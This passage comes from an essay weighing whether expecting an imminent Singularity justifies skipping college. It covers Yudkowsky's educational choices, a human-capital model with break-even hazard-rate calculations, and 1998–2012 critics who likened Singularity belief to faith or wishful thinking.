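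One career is weak evidence for such a broad rule, and Yudkowsky allowed that one or two people who asked for a degree might have meant it. The project's lack of money was more awkward for him. In March 2001 he had written that coding would begin when the institute could afford another four or five programmers, and twenty months later he was still raising money for a fellowship. The project needed funds at least as much as it needed his time, so a credential that brought in donors sooner could have saved time overall. His argument that the years were too valuable to spend on a degree therefore depends on his other argument, that a degree would not have persuaded the donors.

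Grigg (2002) guessed that Yudkowsky skipped college because he was afraid someone else would make the discoveries while he was "toiling away in college". Nothing Yudkowsky wrote in reply to Finney supports this. It would also have been a poor motive by Yudkowsky's own Principles, under which one Singularitarian's success counts as every other's.

Yudkowsky was unusual on the list in planning his education around the Singularity. Many others there knew about the idea, but hardly any of them brought it up when they discussed degrees in these years. In October 1999 mjg223 (1999), in *Re[2]: Degrees vs. smarts* mentioned having spent the day on applications to graduate programmes in cognitive science and AI, subjects that Yudkowsky thought there was no time to study formally. In the same thread Bryan Moss said that he would take Robin Hanson's word on economics over Yudkowsky's even if Yudkowsky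 had read hundreds of economics books, because a university forces people to study the parts of a subject they would not have picked for themselves. J. R. Molloy made fun of the idea in 2001 by asking whether there was time for degrees when "the Singularity is coming, the Singularity is coming". Leitl answered seriously that there was, since a doctorate would take five years, or eight at most.

### What training the work required

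Yudkowsky and Leitl agreed that building an AI would take a great deal of learning. Leitl's list included how the brain works at every level, hardware design, supercomputing and parallel programming, and he recommended reading the journals for a couple of hours every day. Yudkowsky said he thought very highly of several branches of brain science, and that if he ever took a doctorate it would be in cognitive science, because academic AI was "not very advanced". They disagreed about whether a person could learn all this while doing the work. Leitl thought not, since making something that thinks is "not at all like" plumbing. He expected a self-taught builder to discover late that a surprising number of people had already tried similar approaches.

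The work also required more of each person as the plan changed. The January 2000 version could use many ordinary programmers, because volunteers and companies would share the work. By April 2001 the document began with a note that much of it was obsolete, and the institute now planned to use a small private team. That July Yudkowsky wrote that coding an AI would need "continuous creativity and deep understanding" from everyone on the project.

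Yudkowsky's web page "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer" described the people he wanted. Kaufman (2017) dates the page to 2003 and quotes several passages from it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI*. Yudkowsky wrote that some tasks could be split off from the deep problems, and that these mainly required programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output". He added that there might be only a limited number of such places for "nongeniuses", with very tight competition, and that some knowledge of cognitive science would help. He was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but he would not hold anyone's "reckless youth" against them. He said he wrote much of the page expressly to scare people away.

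Kaufman had gone back to the page because a machine-learning researcher had cited it as obviously the work of a crank. Kaufman himself had at first thought it was a parody. When he asked about it in 2017, Yudkowsky compared it to an old scientific paper whose conclusions he would no longer defend, but he did not retract it.

The page gave most students little reason to leave college. Someone who quit to apply would have been competing for a handful of jobs that required programming experience. Yudkowsky had written in the plan of 2000 that the cause needed "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", and that institutions like the one he proposed typically get about 80% of their money from a few large donors. A student who accepted the deadline but could not be one of the programmers would therefore have done most for the cause by earning a lot of money quickly, which in many fields requires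 a degree.

### Which came first

Wired also reported that Yudkowsky came across Vinge's idea at age 11, though in his own accounts he dated the discovery much later. If Wired was right, he would have known about the Singularity throughout the usual high school years, and it could have been his reason for leaving school.

In the message of September 1998, Yudkowsky recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library and coming across the Singularity on page 47. He thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." His essay "Staring into the Singularity" followed a few months later, in November 1996. Since he was born on 11 September 1979, he was 16 or had just turned 17 when he read the page. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008) also gives 1996 as the year he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion.

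In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky also wrote that at 11 he had planned to spend his life on nanotechnology, which may explain how that age got into the story. In another message, from November 1998, he recalled reading *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a popular book about radical technology, at 10 or 11, and called it his first real introduction to the subject outside science fiction. A reporter could easily have confused one book with the other. Yudkowsky's own account from 1998 is better evidence, because he wrote it only two years after the event and it agrees with what he wrote ten years later.

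His school record also shows that the Singularity cannot have been the reason he left school. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Genius and Y chromosomes*, mentions that he took the SAT, the American college entrance test, at 11, while he was in seventh grade. Seventh graders normally finish high school five years later, which for him would have been the summer of 1996, at about the time he opened Vinge's book. He had already left school by then. The Singularity could have been the reason he did not go on to college, which is the decision he was defending to Grigg, Leitl and Finney.

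Yudkowsky's test result is another reason to be careful about applying his case to other people. He scored 1410 out of 1600, the second-highest total that year in a talent search covering eight Midwestern states, and a child like that gets less from an ordinary classroom than most children do. But he did not think the score made him the equal of an educated adult. In *The ways of child prodigies* (Yudkowsky, 2005), he wrote that he had been nothing like a high-school graduate with the same score, knowing more in some ways and less in others.

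Yudkowsky was already out of school when he found the argument that there was no time for it, so he may have accepted the argument because it justified staying out. He had proposed a test for such cases in 1998, when he wrote that a good philosophy contradicts its owner's wishes, while a bad one serves "as a means of rationalization". Vinge's idea passed this test on Yudkowsky's career, because he gave up his plans for nanotechnology, but it required no change in his schooling.

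This makes his example a weak guide for a student who is already enrolled. Leaving partway through means giving up a degree that the student has partly paid for, and Yudkowsky never had to weigh that against the Singularity. It does not show that he was rationalising, though. He kept refusing to get a degree when people he respected told him that this was losing him support, and he said plainly that he would take one if it were quick.

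## Does a short timeline make long training pointless? The argument worked through

Yudkowsky said he would accept a doctorate that took him a month but refuse one that took eight years. Economists similarly weigh schooling against the time it takes, and their standard model relates its value to the years left to use it.

### Why less time means less training

Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, described a person who divides each year between earning and learning. ("Human capital" is the economists' term for skills that raise a person's pay.) A unit of skill brings in an amount a each year, loses a fraction δ of its value each year as it goes stale, and stops paying at a retirement date T. If the interest rate is r, one more unit of skill at time t is worth

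P(t) = a/(r + δ) × [1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))]

The part in square brackets is close to 1 when retirement is far away and falls to 0 on the last day. If interest and staleness together come to 5% a year, a skill that earns a dollar a year is worth about $17.30 to someone with 40 years of work ahead, $7.90 to someone with ten and $4.40 to someone with five. Losing three-quarters of a 40-year working life removes only a little over half of the skill's value, because interest and staleness had already reduced the value of the later years.

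Ben-Porath used this to explain why people do most of their studying when they are young: they have the longest time to collect the returns. Someone who believes that machines will end paid work in ten years is in effect choosing an earlier T, so the core of the obsolescence argument is ordinary economics. But in the model, an earlier T reduces training without eliminating it. Ben-Porath assumed that a little study in any year is cheap and that each further bit costs more, so some study is worth its cost as long as any working time remains. With a short timeline, a doctorate might therefore no longer be worthwhile, while a weekend course still is. Universities mostly sell degrees in blocks of several years, so a student has to decide whether to go at all.

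Ben-Porath also assumed that people know T with certainty. Nobody knows the date of the Singularity, and that uncertainty changes the answer a good deal.

### People who learned that they had more or less time

There is some evidence that people study less when they expect to die sooner. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder whose symptoms usually begin in middle adulthood. The child of an affected parent has an even chance of carrying the mutation, so the study could compare people who had started with the same risk, only some of whom turned out to have the disease. People with the mutation completed less education and job training. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was around 1.0, meaning that a 10% shorter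 life expectancy went with roughly 10% less college attendance.

In Sri Lanka the change went the other way. Between 1946 and 1953 deaths in childbirth fell by 70%, from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births, as the government added hospitals and midwives and ran free ambulances. Women had about five children each, so the old rate meant a lifetime risk of around 9%. *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* (Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, 2009) examined whether girls then got more schooling. It compared districts where the risk had fallen a lot with districts where it had fallen less, years before the decline with years after it, and girls with boys. Boys had the same new clinics, but safer childbirth did not lengthen their lives, so their schooling shows roughly how girls' schooling would have changed without the fall in deaths.

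Girls gained 1.5 years of expected life between the ages of 15 and 65, an increase of 4.1%. Their schooling rose by 0.17 years, or 4.0%, and their literacy by one percentage point. The elasticity is between 0.6 and 1.0, close to the Huntington's result.

The Sri Lankan study better isolates the effect of expecting a longer life. Early Huntington's disease could make studying harder as well as less rewarding, whereas the risk of dying in childbirth ten years later does not make a schoolgirl ill. But nobody recorded what the families believed, so Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney had to assume that they noticed the danger was falling, which seems likely for a risk that large.

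Both studies support the idea that a shorter horizon justifies less schooling, but their numbers may not apply to the Singularity. An 18-year-old who expects it in ten years, and would otherwise have worked until 65, expects to lose 37 working years. In Sri Lanka, each extra year of life expectancy added 0.11 years of schooling. At that rate, losing 37 years would mean 4.1 fewer years of schooling, which happens to be about the length of a bachelor's degree. But the estimate comes from a change of a year and a half in the life expectancy of girls who averaged about four years of school, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a change 25 times as large. These families also had better evidence about how long they would live than anyone can get from a forecast about AI.

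### The obsolescence argument with numbers

Written out in steps, the obsolescence argument is:

1. Training costs time and money now and pays through higher earnings later.
2. Machines will soon make the skill worthless.
3. So the higher earnings will stop before they have covered the cost.
4. Therefore the training is not worth starting.

Hardly anyone would dispute step 1, and step 4 follows from step 3 for a student who cares only about money. The argument depends on whether "soon" in step 2 is soon enough for step 3.

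Suppose a four-year degree costs $55,000 a year in fees and lost wages, then adds $30,000 a year to the graduate's pay until the Singularity, when all extra pay ends. These are round figures for illustration, with no discounting of future money. The degree costs $220,000, which the graduate would take about seven years and four months to earn back. Students who knew the date of the Singularity would therefore gain financially by enrolling if it was more than about 11 years and four months away.

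Since they don't know it, suppose instead that the Singularity has the same chance h of happening in each year if it has not happened yet. This is a constant hazard rate. The chance of reaching any given year then shrinks by a factor of 1 − h for each year further ahead. In thousands of dollars, the expected cost of the four years is 55 × [1 − (1 − h)^4]/h, and the expected extra pay afterwards is 30 × (1 − h)^4/h. The extra pay is larger if

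(1 − h)^4 > 55/85

which is true when h is below about 10%. The sum lets the career run on without limit, but stopping it after 40 years lowers the break-even rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

A hazard rate of 10% a year is a strong belief, because it implies a 41% chance of the Singularity within five years and a 65% chance within ten. On these figures, someone less confident than that should start the degree. Students who have already started need to be even more confident before they leave, because they have already spent some of the time and money and cannot get it back.

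| Years of study left | Yearly chance above which finishing does not pay | Chance of a Singularity within five years at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10% | 42% |
| 3 | 14% | 52% |
| 2 | 20% | 66% |
| 1 | 35% | 89% |

Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* reported that Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career by the end of the decade, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". With exactly five years left, a new student would spend $220,000 on a degree and earn an extra $30,000 from it, so Jurković would be right. But a student with the same five years left and only one year of college to go would spend $55,000 and earn an extra $120,000, so finishing would be worthwhile. Jurković counts the working year lost to college but not the higher pay in the years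 that remain.

### Two students who agree about the next five years

Instead of a constant hazard, suppose a student thinks that the Singularity will come in exactly five years with probability p, and that otherwise the degree will bring 40 years of extra pay. By enrolling, the student loses $190,000 if the Singularity comes then and gains $980,000 if it doesn't. Not enrolling is better only if 190p is greater than 980(1 − p), which means p must be above about 84%.

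Two students, Anna and Ben, both put the chance of a Singularity within five years at 60%. Anna thinks it will happen in the fifth year or not during her career, perhaps because she expects the current line of research either to succeed by then or to stall. Ben thinks that each year, if it hasn't happened yet, it has about a 17% chance of happening, which gives the same 60% over five years. On average, enrolling gains Anna $278,000 but loses Ben $85,000.

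Anna and Ben have the same forecast for the next five years, yet Anna should enrol and Ben should not, because they differ about what happens afterward. Anna expects a full career if she gets past the fifth year. Ben thinks every later year is as risky as the last, so even if he gets that far, he is unlikely to use the degree for long. A student who says only that the Singularity will "probably" come by 2031 has not said enough to settle whether to enrol.

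Similarly, a student who fully believed Vinge's dates could still have had good reason to start college in 1996. Suppose the student thought the Singularity was equally likely to arrive in any year from 2005 to 2030. Graduating in 2000 would have given them at least four or five years of extra pay, and about 17 on average. If the ratio of cost to extra pay was the same as in the example, the degree would have covered its cost in about nine cases out of ten.

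### How far to trust the figures

The $30,000 in extra yearly pay is the least certain number. The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026) reports a study in which the American college wage premium fell between 2022 and 2026 to its mid-1990s level, with AI explaining a third of the fall. If the extra pay were $20,000 a year, the break-even hazard rate would drop from 10% to 7.5%. Discounting future money by 3% a year has almost the same effect, and the two changes together bring the rate below 5%. A fairly moderate belief in the Singularity would then make the degree a bad investment.

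The calculation assumed that the extra pay from a degree would end suddenly, but it could also shrink gradually. If AI cut that extra pay by a fixed percentage every year from the day of enrolment, a decline of about 9% a year would be enough to stop the degree from paying off. A soft takeoff can therefore ruin the investment much as a hard one can, although the student would have more warning.

The cost could fall too. Much of the $55,000 is wages the student gives up, and the obsolescence argument tends to assume that AI will eliminate the graduate's job but not the one the student could have had at 18. If machines took the entry-level jobs first and only $20,000 of fees remained, the break-even rate would double to about 20%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how beginners used to learn at work because their routine output helped pay for their training, and predicts that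 people will have to set time aside for practice as AI takes over that output. That weakens the advice to skip college and learn on the job.

AI also seems unlikely to make everything in a degree worthless at once. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence*, modelled a school that teaches more of the skills AI helps it teach, without accounting for AI also lowering the wages for those skills. In a pilot survey, 20 educators rated how much AI would improve the teaching of 90 skills. Peterson compared their ratings with an index, built using a language model, of how replaceable each skill would be over the next five to ten years. The rankings agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.38 on a scale where 1 would mean the same order. This is poor evidence about what AI will do, because it compares the opinions of 20 people with the output of a language model. But if the pattern is real,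 it gives students a reason to change subjects before they consider leaving.

Peterson also considers the possibility that AI hurts the middle level of a skill most, so that basic or advanced training pays better than intermediate training. In that case, a student who leaves halfway may have stopped at the worst point.

The obsolescence argument is stronger against long professional training. A Fortune headline of February 2026 summarises the view of Jad Tarifi, a former Google executive, that degrees in law and medicine are a waste of time because AI will catch up by graduation. Training that costs c a year for k years and then adds w a year to earnings is worth its cost if (1 − h)^k > c/(c + w), where h is the hazard rate. At a hazard rate of 10% and a cost of $55,000 a year, a four-year degree has to add about $29,000 a year and an eleven-year medical training about $120,000. At 20%, the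 medical training has to add about $585,000. Doctors' pay might well meet the lower threshold, particularly since residents earn a salary while they train, but few careers would meet the higher one.

### Leaving and coming back

So far the calculation has treated not enrolling as final. If a person can enrol later, that option has value, because by then they will know more about when the Singularity is coming.

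Suppose a student in Anna's position waits five years and enrols only if there has been no Singularity. If there is no Singularity, waiting costs five years of extra pay, or $150,000. If there is one, waiting saves $190,000. Waiting is therefore better than enrolling now when p is above about 44%, compared with 84% if the alternative is never enrolling. Anna, at 60%, should wait if she can. This supports the point behind Yudkowsky's question to Finney, "Can I have those six years back?" A student can regret going to college too early more than going too late, even when an early Singularity is less likely than not.

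But this works only if the student returns. Leitl had warned that such opportunities close with age, and Crocker could have enrolled at any time but never did. If only half of those who plan to return do, the threshold goes back up to about 75%. After five years away, someone may also have a family to support, or a salary that makes the wages lost by studying higher than they were at 18.

The regrets also differ in how long they last. If an early Singularity brings either extinction or so much wealth that savings no longer matter, the $190,000 a student saves by staying out of college is useful for five years at most. A person who skips college for good and has a normal career earns less for 40 years. Students who borrow to pay their fees lose even less in the early case, because the lender can collect only if the world goes on.

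The value of waiting also depends on what the student expects to learn. Ben has no reason to wait for news, because he assumes a constant hazard rate. If he waits a year and nothing happens, his outlook will be exactly the same as before, and if the degree was worth starting, he will have lost a year. Anna does have a reason to wait, because she will find out in her fifth year whether the Singularity happens.

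*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes government investments that are worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise, from strategies that make sense only on one timeline. For a student, dropping out for good makes sense only if transformative AI arrives early. A leave of absence depends less on an early date, because the university holds the student's place while they try the outside work. In the example, a year away costs $30,000 of extra pay at the end of a career if no Singularity comes. Enrolling also keeps a choice open, since a student who starts in September commits to only one year of the four and can leave if the evidence changes.

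### What employers are paying for

The break-even rates in the table assume that students get none of the extra pay unless they graduate. That would be odd if employers were paying for what students had learned, because someone who leaves after three years has presumably learned about three-quarters of what a graduate has.

The economist Bryan Caplan estimates that around 80% of the benefit of education to students comes from signalling, as Aaronson explains in *Review of Bryan Caplan’s The Case Against Education*. In his view, a degree shows employers that its holder was already intelligent, conscientious and willing to conform. As evidence, Caplan points to the "sheepskin effect", the large jump in pay for completing a degree compared with the tiny gain for each earlier year. He also asks why students are so pleased when a snowstorm cancels a class they are paying for.

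Caplan's signalling view gives little support to the obsolescence argument. If employers are paying for evidence of character, a degree would keep its value for as long as they still hired people, even if AI made everything on the syllabus obsolete. The signalling view also implies that leaving late is costly. If each year of college added $7,500 to yearly pay, as it might if only learning counted, a student who left after three years would keep a gain of $22,500 a year, and the final year would be financially worthwhile only at hazard rates below about 9%. If the whole $30,000 comes with the diploma, the final year is worthwhile at any hazard rate below 35%.

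Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, agrees with Caplan about much of school before college, and was glad to get out of it by 15. But he credits the hard assignments in his university mathematics and computing courses with turning him from "another math-competition punk" into someone who could write research papers. He says he could in principle have learned the material alone, "but in reality I wouldn't have". He expects Caplan to answer that of course college is useful for people who become professors. That exception would weaken the urgency argument considerably, because the people urged to leave college are often the ones who would do research.

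### Urgency and the time left

The urgency argument needs different premises:

1. People must finish certain work before a catastrophe or the Singularity.
2. This person's contribution would make a difference to it.
3. Years in school are years taken from the work.
4. Therefore this person should leave school and start.

All three premises have met with objections. Yudkowsky stated the first in March 1999, when he wrote that without some kind of transhuman intelligence "real soon, we're dead meat". The subscriber den Otter quoted this and replied that some people might survive, and that they needed a spacecraft to get out of harm's way. In November 1996, Tim Freeman, who did not read the list, had told Yudkowsky that reaching the Singularity as soon as possible should not be the interim goal. Yudkowsky (1996) forwarded their exchange to the list in *Interim purpose*. On the second premise,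 Yudkowsky told Jones that neither history nor morality supports the idea that individuals are powerless to change the world. Some people have changed the world, but that is not evidence that a particular 19-year-old will.

The case against school rests on the third premise, which ignores what training does to the work that comes after it. Suppose that k years of training multiply a person's yearly output by m, and that T years are left. Without training the person produces T units, and with it m(T − k). Training is better if

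T > km/(m − 1)

For a four-year degree, T must be more than 12 years if training raises output by half (m = 1.5), and more than eight if it doubles output. T must exceed four years however much a person learns, because the degree takes that long.

The dates Yudkowsky gave in that March 1999 message are enough to apply this to his own case. The table shows how many times more productive he would have had to become for training to be worthwhile, if it took four years (a degree) or eight (Leitl's upper limit for a doctorate).

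| Yudkowsky's estimate in March 1999 | Years left | Four years of training | Eight years of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest war fought with nanotechnology, 2003 | 4 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| Most optimistic date for his own AI project, 2006 | 7 | 2.3 times | Never worthwhile |
| Realistic estimate for the war, before 2015 | Up to 16 | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| Realistic estimate for a self-improving AI, 2020 | 21 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |

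On the dates he called most realistic, a four-year degree had to make him only a fifth to a third more productive to be worthwhile. On the early dates, it had to more than double his output, or could not be worthwhile at all. His refusal to study makes sense mainly as a plan for the early dates. He could defend that plan by saying his work would matter most if the deadline came early, since a later one would give other people time to join in. But then he would have to be useful without the training, and Leitl doubted that a self-taught builder would be.

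The formula adds up each year's output, which is reasonable for writing free software or raising money. It fits a project with a single goal less well, because half of a safe AI may be worth nothing. If only a trained person could finish the project, four years of study would be worthwhile even if few years remained afterward, but if an untrained person could finish with a year to spare, studying first would leave too little time. The multiplier m also has to measure the gain over what the person would have learned by working for those four years, which is less than the gain over knowing nothing.

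When the date of the Singularity is uncertain, with a constant chance h of it arriving each year, k years of training are worthwhile if they multiply a person's productivity by a factor m greater than 1/(1 − h)^k. A four-year degree must make the person about 1.5 times as productive if h is 10%, and about 2.4 times if h is 20%.

Caplan's estimate also affects m. Suppose graduates in some field produce 50% more than people without degrees, but only a fifth of this comes from anything they learned. The real multiplier is then 1.1, and a four-year degree would take 44 years to make up for the working time lost. This is a better argument for skipping college than most of those on the Extropian list, but it depends on Caplan's 80% figure, which Aaronson's account suggests is wrong for researchers. It also leaves out how a credential can help with the work. If a doctorate had persuaded donors to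 fund the Singularity Institute's programmers, as Finney thought it might, it would have raised Yudkowsky's output even if he had learned nothing.

### "Forever" and the end of the world

The postponement argument relies on having unlimited time to catch up later, but with unlimited time, any use of the next few years seems a small loss. Four years of college take up the same share of an endless life as four years without holidays or friends, so a person who can "spare a few decades" can spare four years for a degree. Unlimited time therefore gives no reason to prefer one use of those years to another, which may be part of why critics later suspected such reasoning of being an excuse.

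Yudkowsky spent the years on work because of the deadline. Without it, he could have gone to college, had a life and built his AI at 60. So the postponement argument rules out college only when combined with the urgency argument. College then has to meet the same test as before, which is whether enough time is left for better work to make up for the time spent training.

In the March 1999 message Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". Three months later he told Jones that he would have forever to catch up if things worked out. By his own figures, anything he put off until after the Singularity had at least a 70% chance of being lost. For someone who could not affect the outcome and only wanted as good a life as possible, those odds were a reason to live that life now. Yudkowsky could justify waiting only on the grounds that his work might improve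 the odds, and he had said that he would do the work whatever they were.

The extinction argument starts from odds like these but reaches the opposite conclusion, since a plan is worth little if nobody will be alive to benefit from it. Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later left, told Forbes: "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The financial calculation is the same whether extra pay stops because the graduate is dead or because nobody needs the skill, so the break-even hazard rate is still about 10% for someone who has not started and 35% for someone with a year to go.

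But if the advice is to take what is good now, it matters whether the student likes college. An 18-year-old who loves studying Greek has a good reason to continue even if they expect to die at 25. Ben-Porath's model leaves this out because it assumes that people study only to earn more. Suppose a year of college is worth $25,000 more to a student than a year in the job they would otherwise have, because of the friends, the free time or the subject. The net cost then falls to $30,000 a year, and the break-even rate rises to 16%. For a student who hates college, the rate falls below 10%.

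A student who expected to die before graduating would have no particular reason to take a job trying to prevent extinction unless they thought they could help. Blair became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which makes more sense as a response to urgency than to that expectation.

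## 1998 to 2012: critics who called it faith, wishful thinking or an excuse

A break-even hazard rate is useful only to someone who bases their own estimate on evidence. Between 1998 and 2012, several critics argued that believers in a near Singularity based theirs on something closer to religious faith, or on hope. Other critics did not question believers' motives but thought the forecast was wrong.

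### Thirteen comments on Vinge

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that people rarely stayed on one point long enough to test it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen of them commented, and Vinge replied. Members of the Extropians' list then debated the subject for two weeks that September.

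In his own comment, Hanson argued against runaway improvement. Vinge's argument works only if the next improvement stays about as easy to find as the last one, and Hanson thought people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, for example, so the gain from further schooling eventually falls off. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks had become harder too. In Yudkowsky's series, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. If each doubling also took twice as much work, the doublings would keep coming every two years instead of speeding up.

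In June 1998, Hanson modelled economic growth since 10,000 BC in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* and suggested that a much faster kind of growth might begin in roughly another 150 years, which would be too late to give students at the time a reason to rethink college.

Max More expected AI to match people eventually but doubted that it would then race ahead. He pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and had not worked out how to raise it. Even a superhuman mind would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people, so he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". For someone choosing a career, that would be much like Vinge's soft takeoff. Alexander Chislenko, another transhumanist, questioned the habit of extrapolating trends at all. Forecasters had extrapolated population growth and then energy use, and both had slowed. Next they turned to space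 travel, but they switched to computer memory and speed before space travel had time to slow. He thought people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak.

The science-fiction writer David Brin came closest to discussing motives. He put the Singularity in a long line of enthusiasms, including Marxism, eugenics and nuclear power, in which bright people had looked to knowledge and technique for a kind of salvation. He observed that these enthusiasms often came with contempt for ordinary society, which is often unkind to "nerds". Brin then said that he too thought a Singularity highly likely: "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He explained that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save people. That danger is a good reason to want a Singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

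None of the thirteen gave advice about school or work, but Nick Bostrom made a point that affects the urgency argument. He wrote that if people can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, they have no reason to try to bring about a good one, because they cannot tell which actions would help. A student who leaves college to improve the outcome therefore has to believe that people can predict at least some of it.

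In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for some years, and that progress after it would be harder to understand. He ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome and no Singularity at all as the second most likely, because people might never learn to manage complex software.

Hanson wrote back, "O.K. Uncle." He had wanted to debate how soon the Singularity would come and how fast things would change afterwards, and he complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions on both but would not defend them. Two days later, in *Singularity* (1998), he asked why he could find no coherent published analysis of the strong version of the idea if so many experts agreed with it. A student deciding whether to start a degree needs answers to both of the questions Hanson had wanted to debate.

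### From "Robot Cult" to millennialism

Later critics wrote more about how believers lived. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, Carrico (2007) matched futurists' promises to the traditional attributes of God, with superintelligence in place of omniscience, extreme longevity in place of omnipotence, and unlimited wealth in place of perfect goodness. Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, argued that each promise gets its meaning from something ordinary that people have to work out together, namely tested knowledge, health care and shared wealth. He thought the grander versions drew people away from that work.

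Carrico's critique bears on life choices, since he saw nothing to gain from "foreswearing the urgencies of today" for an idealised future, or from "the consolations of faith" when there was so much real work to do. He called the movement a "Robot Cult". But he said his critique was not ultimately about technology, and he did not estimate when anyone would build a superhuman AI. A student who sees a 40% chance of one within ten years could accept all his parallels with religion and still not know whether to enrol.

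A commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" made a similar objection to Carrico at the time. The commenter wrote that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for much the same motives, so anyone who wants to know which works has to look at the substance. Another reader answered with Bertrand Russell's rule that if a mistake would be utterly disastrous, people should act only on what is probably true. Utilitarian replied that this would rule out nearly all political action, since one person's chance of changing a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51.

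Both had a point, because they were talking about different probabilities. Spending an evening on a campaign can make sense even if your help will almost certainly not change the result, but it makes much less sense to give up a career because of a premise that is probably false, unless the good you might do is very large.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson (2008) gave five reasons for not spending his life worrying about the Singularity, after reading a Ray Kurzweil book that put it at around 2045. Computer science had taught him to set aside a question like "How can we build a human-level AI?" and look for an easier one that somebody must answer first. He argued that very distant goals often turn out to be the wrong ones, and that others had less need to work on the Singularity because capable people already were. He also took some warning from the Doomsday Argument, a statistical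 argument that people alive today are more likely to be near the end of human history than at its very beginning. Finally, his experience of AI research suggested that human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" away.

The last of these was a bad forecast, and Aaronson later titled a post *On being wrong about AI*. But his point about other people doing the work does not depend on the date, and it challenges the urgency argument's premise that one more person would make a difference. The same point can also favour joining in. Mitchell Porter, one of Hanson's thirteen commentators, agreed that people should divide the labour, and said each person then had to ask what was most important and where they could best contribute. In 2008 very few people worked on making AI safe, so one capable newcomer might have mattered a good deal.

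Yudkowsky also replied, arguing that Aaronson had mistaken not knowing how to build an AI for knowing that it would take a long time. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and still looked that way when they were five years away. This is a fair answer to a prediction of "centuries". But Yudkowsky concluded that people have "very poor ability to predict the timing one way or the other", which is just as much a problem for a student whose plans depend on an early date.

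In 1998 Hanson invited Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital contracts, to comment, but Szabo did not. In 2011 he called the Singularity "basically a religious idea" that was useful for selling AI research to investors. His arguments were nearly all technical. He argued that growth that looks explosive eventually flattens, because physics limits how much matter anyone can compute with. A reader objected that those limits are so remote they might as well be infinite. Szabo also argued that learning programs need accurate simulations, and that people can rarely simulate the real world well enough. He expected computers to keep taking over human abilities one at a time, as they had with arithmetic, and specialised machines to easily beat any general intelligence in the market.

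That last prediction now looks wrong, since the leading commercial AI systems of 2026 are general. Szabo wrote only about the forecast. If he had been right, a student would have had a reason to avoid subjects that machines were about to take over, but not to avoid university.

Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, took the religious comparison furthest, though he was a transhumanist himself. He traced hopes for longer lives in a perfected society from ancient religion through Francis Bacon and the Enlightenment to the Extropians. He saw several features of millennialism, the belief that a transformed world is about to arrive, in the Singularitarians. Many of them thought that wars and governments could not stop technological trends, much as believers think of prophecy, and many expected people like themselves to be among the lucky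 ones. He called the Singularity Institute the "messianic" version because it hoped that a small group would build the machine that saved everyone.

Hughes worried mostly about violence. He thought movements become dangerous when small groups believe that "ordinary laws and goals are now pointless" and that their own actions have world-historical importance. Except for the part about laws, that description would also fit an 18-year-old who leaves college to save the world. But Hughes was puzzled by how little most Singularitarians did. Many apparently believed that AI was likely to bring an apocalypse, yet few had done more than give a couple of dollars to research on friendly AI.

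### When a motive counts as evidence

A 16-year-old who dislikes school has a motive to believe that school will soon be pointless. Someone who longs to matter has a different motive. If the Singularity is ten years away, they may be able to affect the whole future, but if it is two centuries away, that chance belongs to people not yet born. This second motive applies even when the forecast is frightening, so expecting a high chance of extinction does not rule out wishful thinking.

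Neither motive makes the predicted date wrong. A pupil who hopes for a snow day is sometimes right that it will snow. But a motive does affect how much weight other people should give to the believer's conviction.

Suppose that disinterested students who study the case for a near Singularity accept it 60% of the time if it is sound and 20% of the time if it isn't. Someone who gives the case a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 75% on learning that one such student has accepted it. Now suppose that half of the students who hate school would accept the case however weak it was, and the other half judge it as the disinterested students do. As a group, they accept it 80% of the time if it is sound and 60% of the time if it isn't. Learning that one of them has accepted it should raise the 50% only to 57%. The motive makes the student's opinion much weaker evidence for the Singularity,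 but it isn't evidence against it, and it doesn't affect the argument itself, which anyone can check.

Some facts about a person suggest that a motive explains their belief. One is that the belief came after the choice. Yudkowsky left school before he held the belief, though he may already have held it when he decided to skip college.

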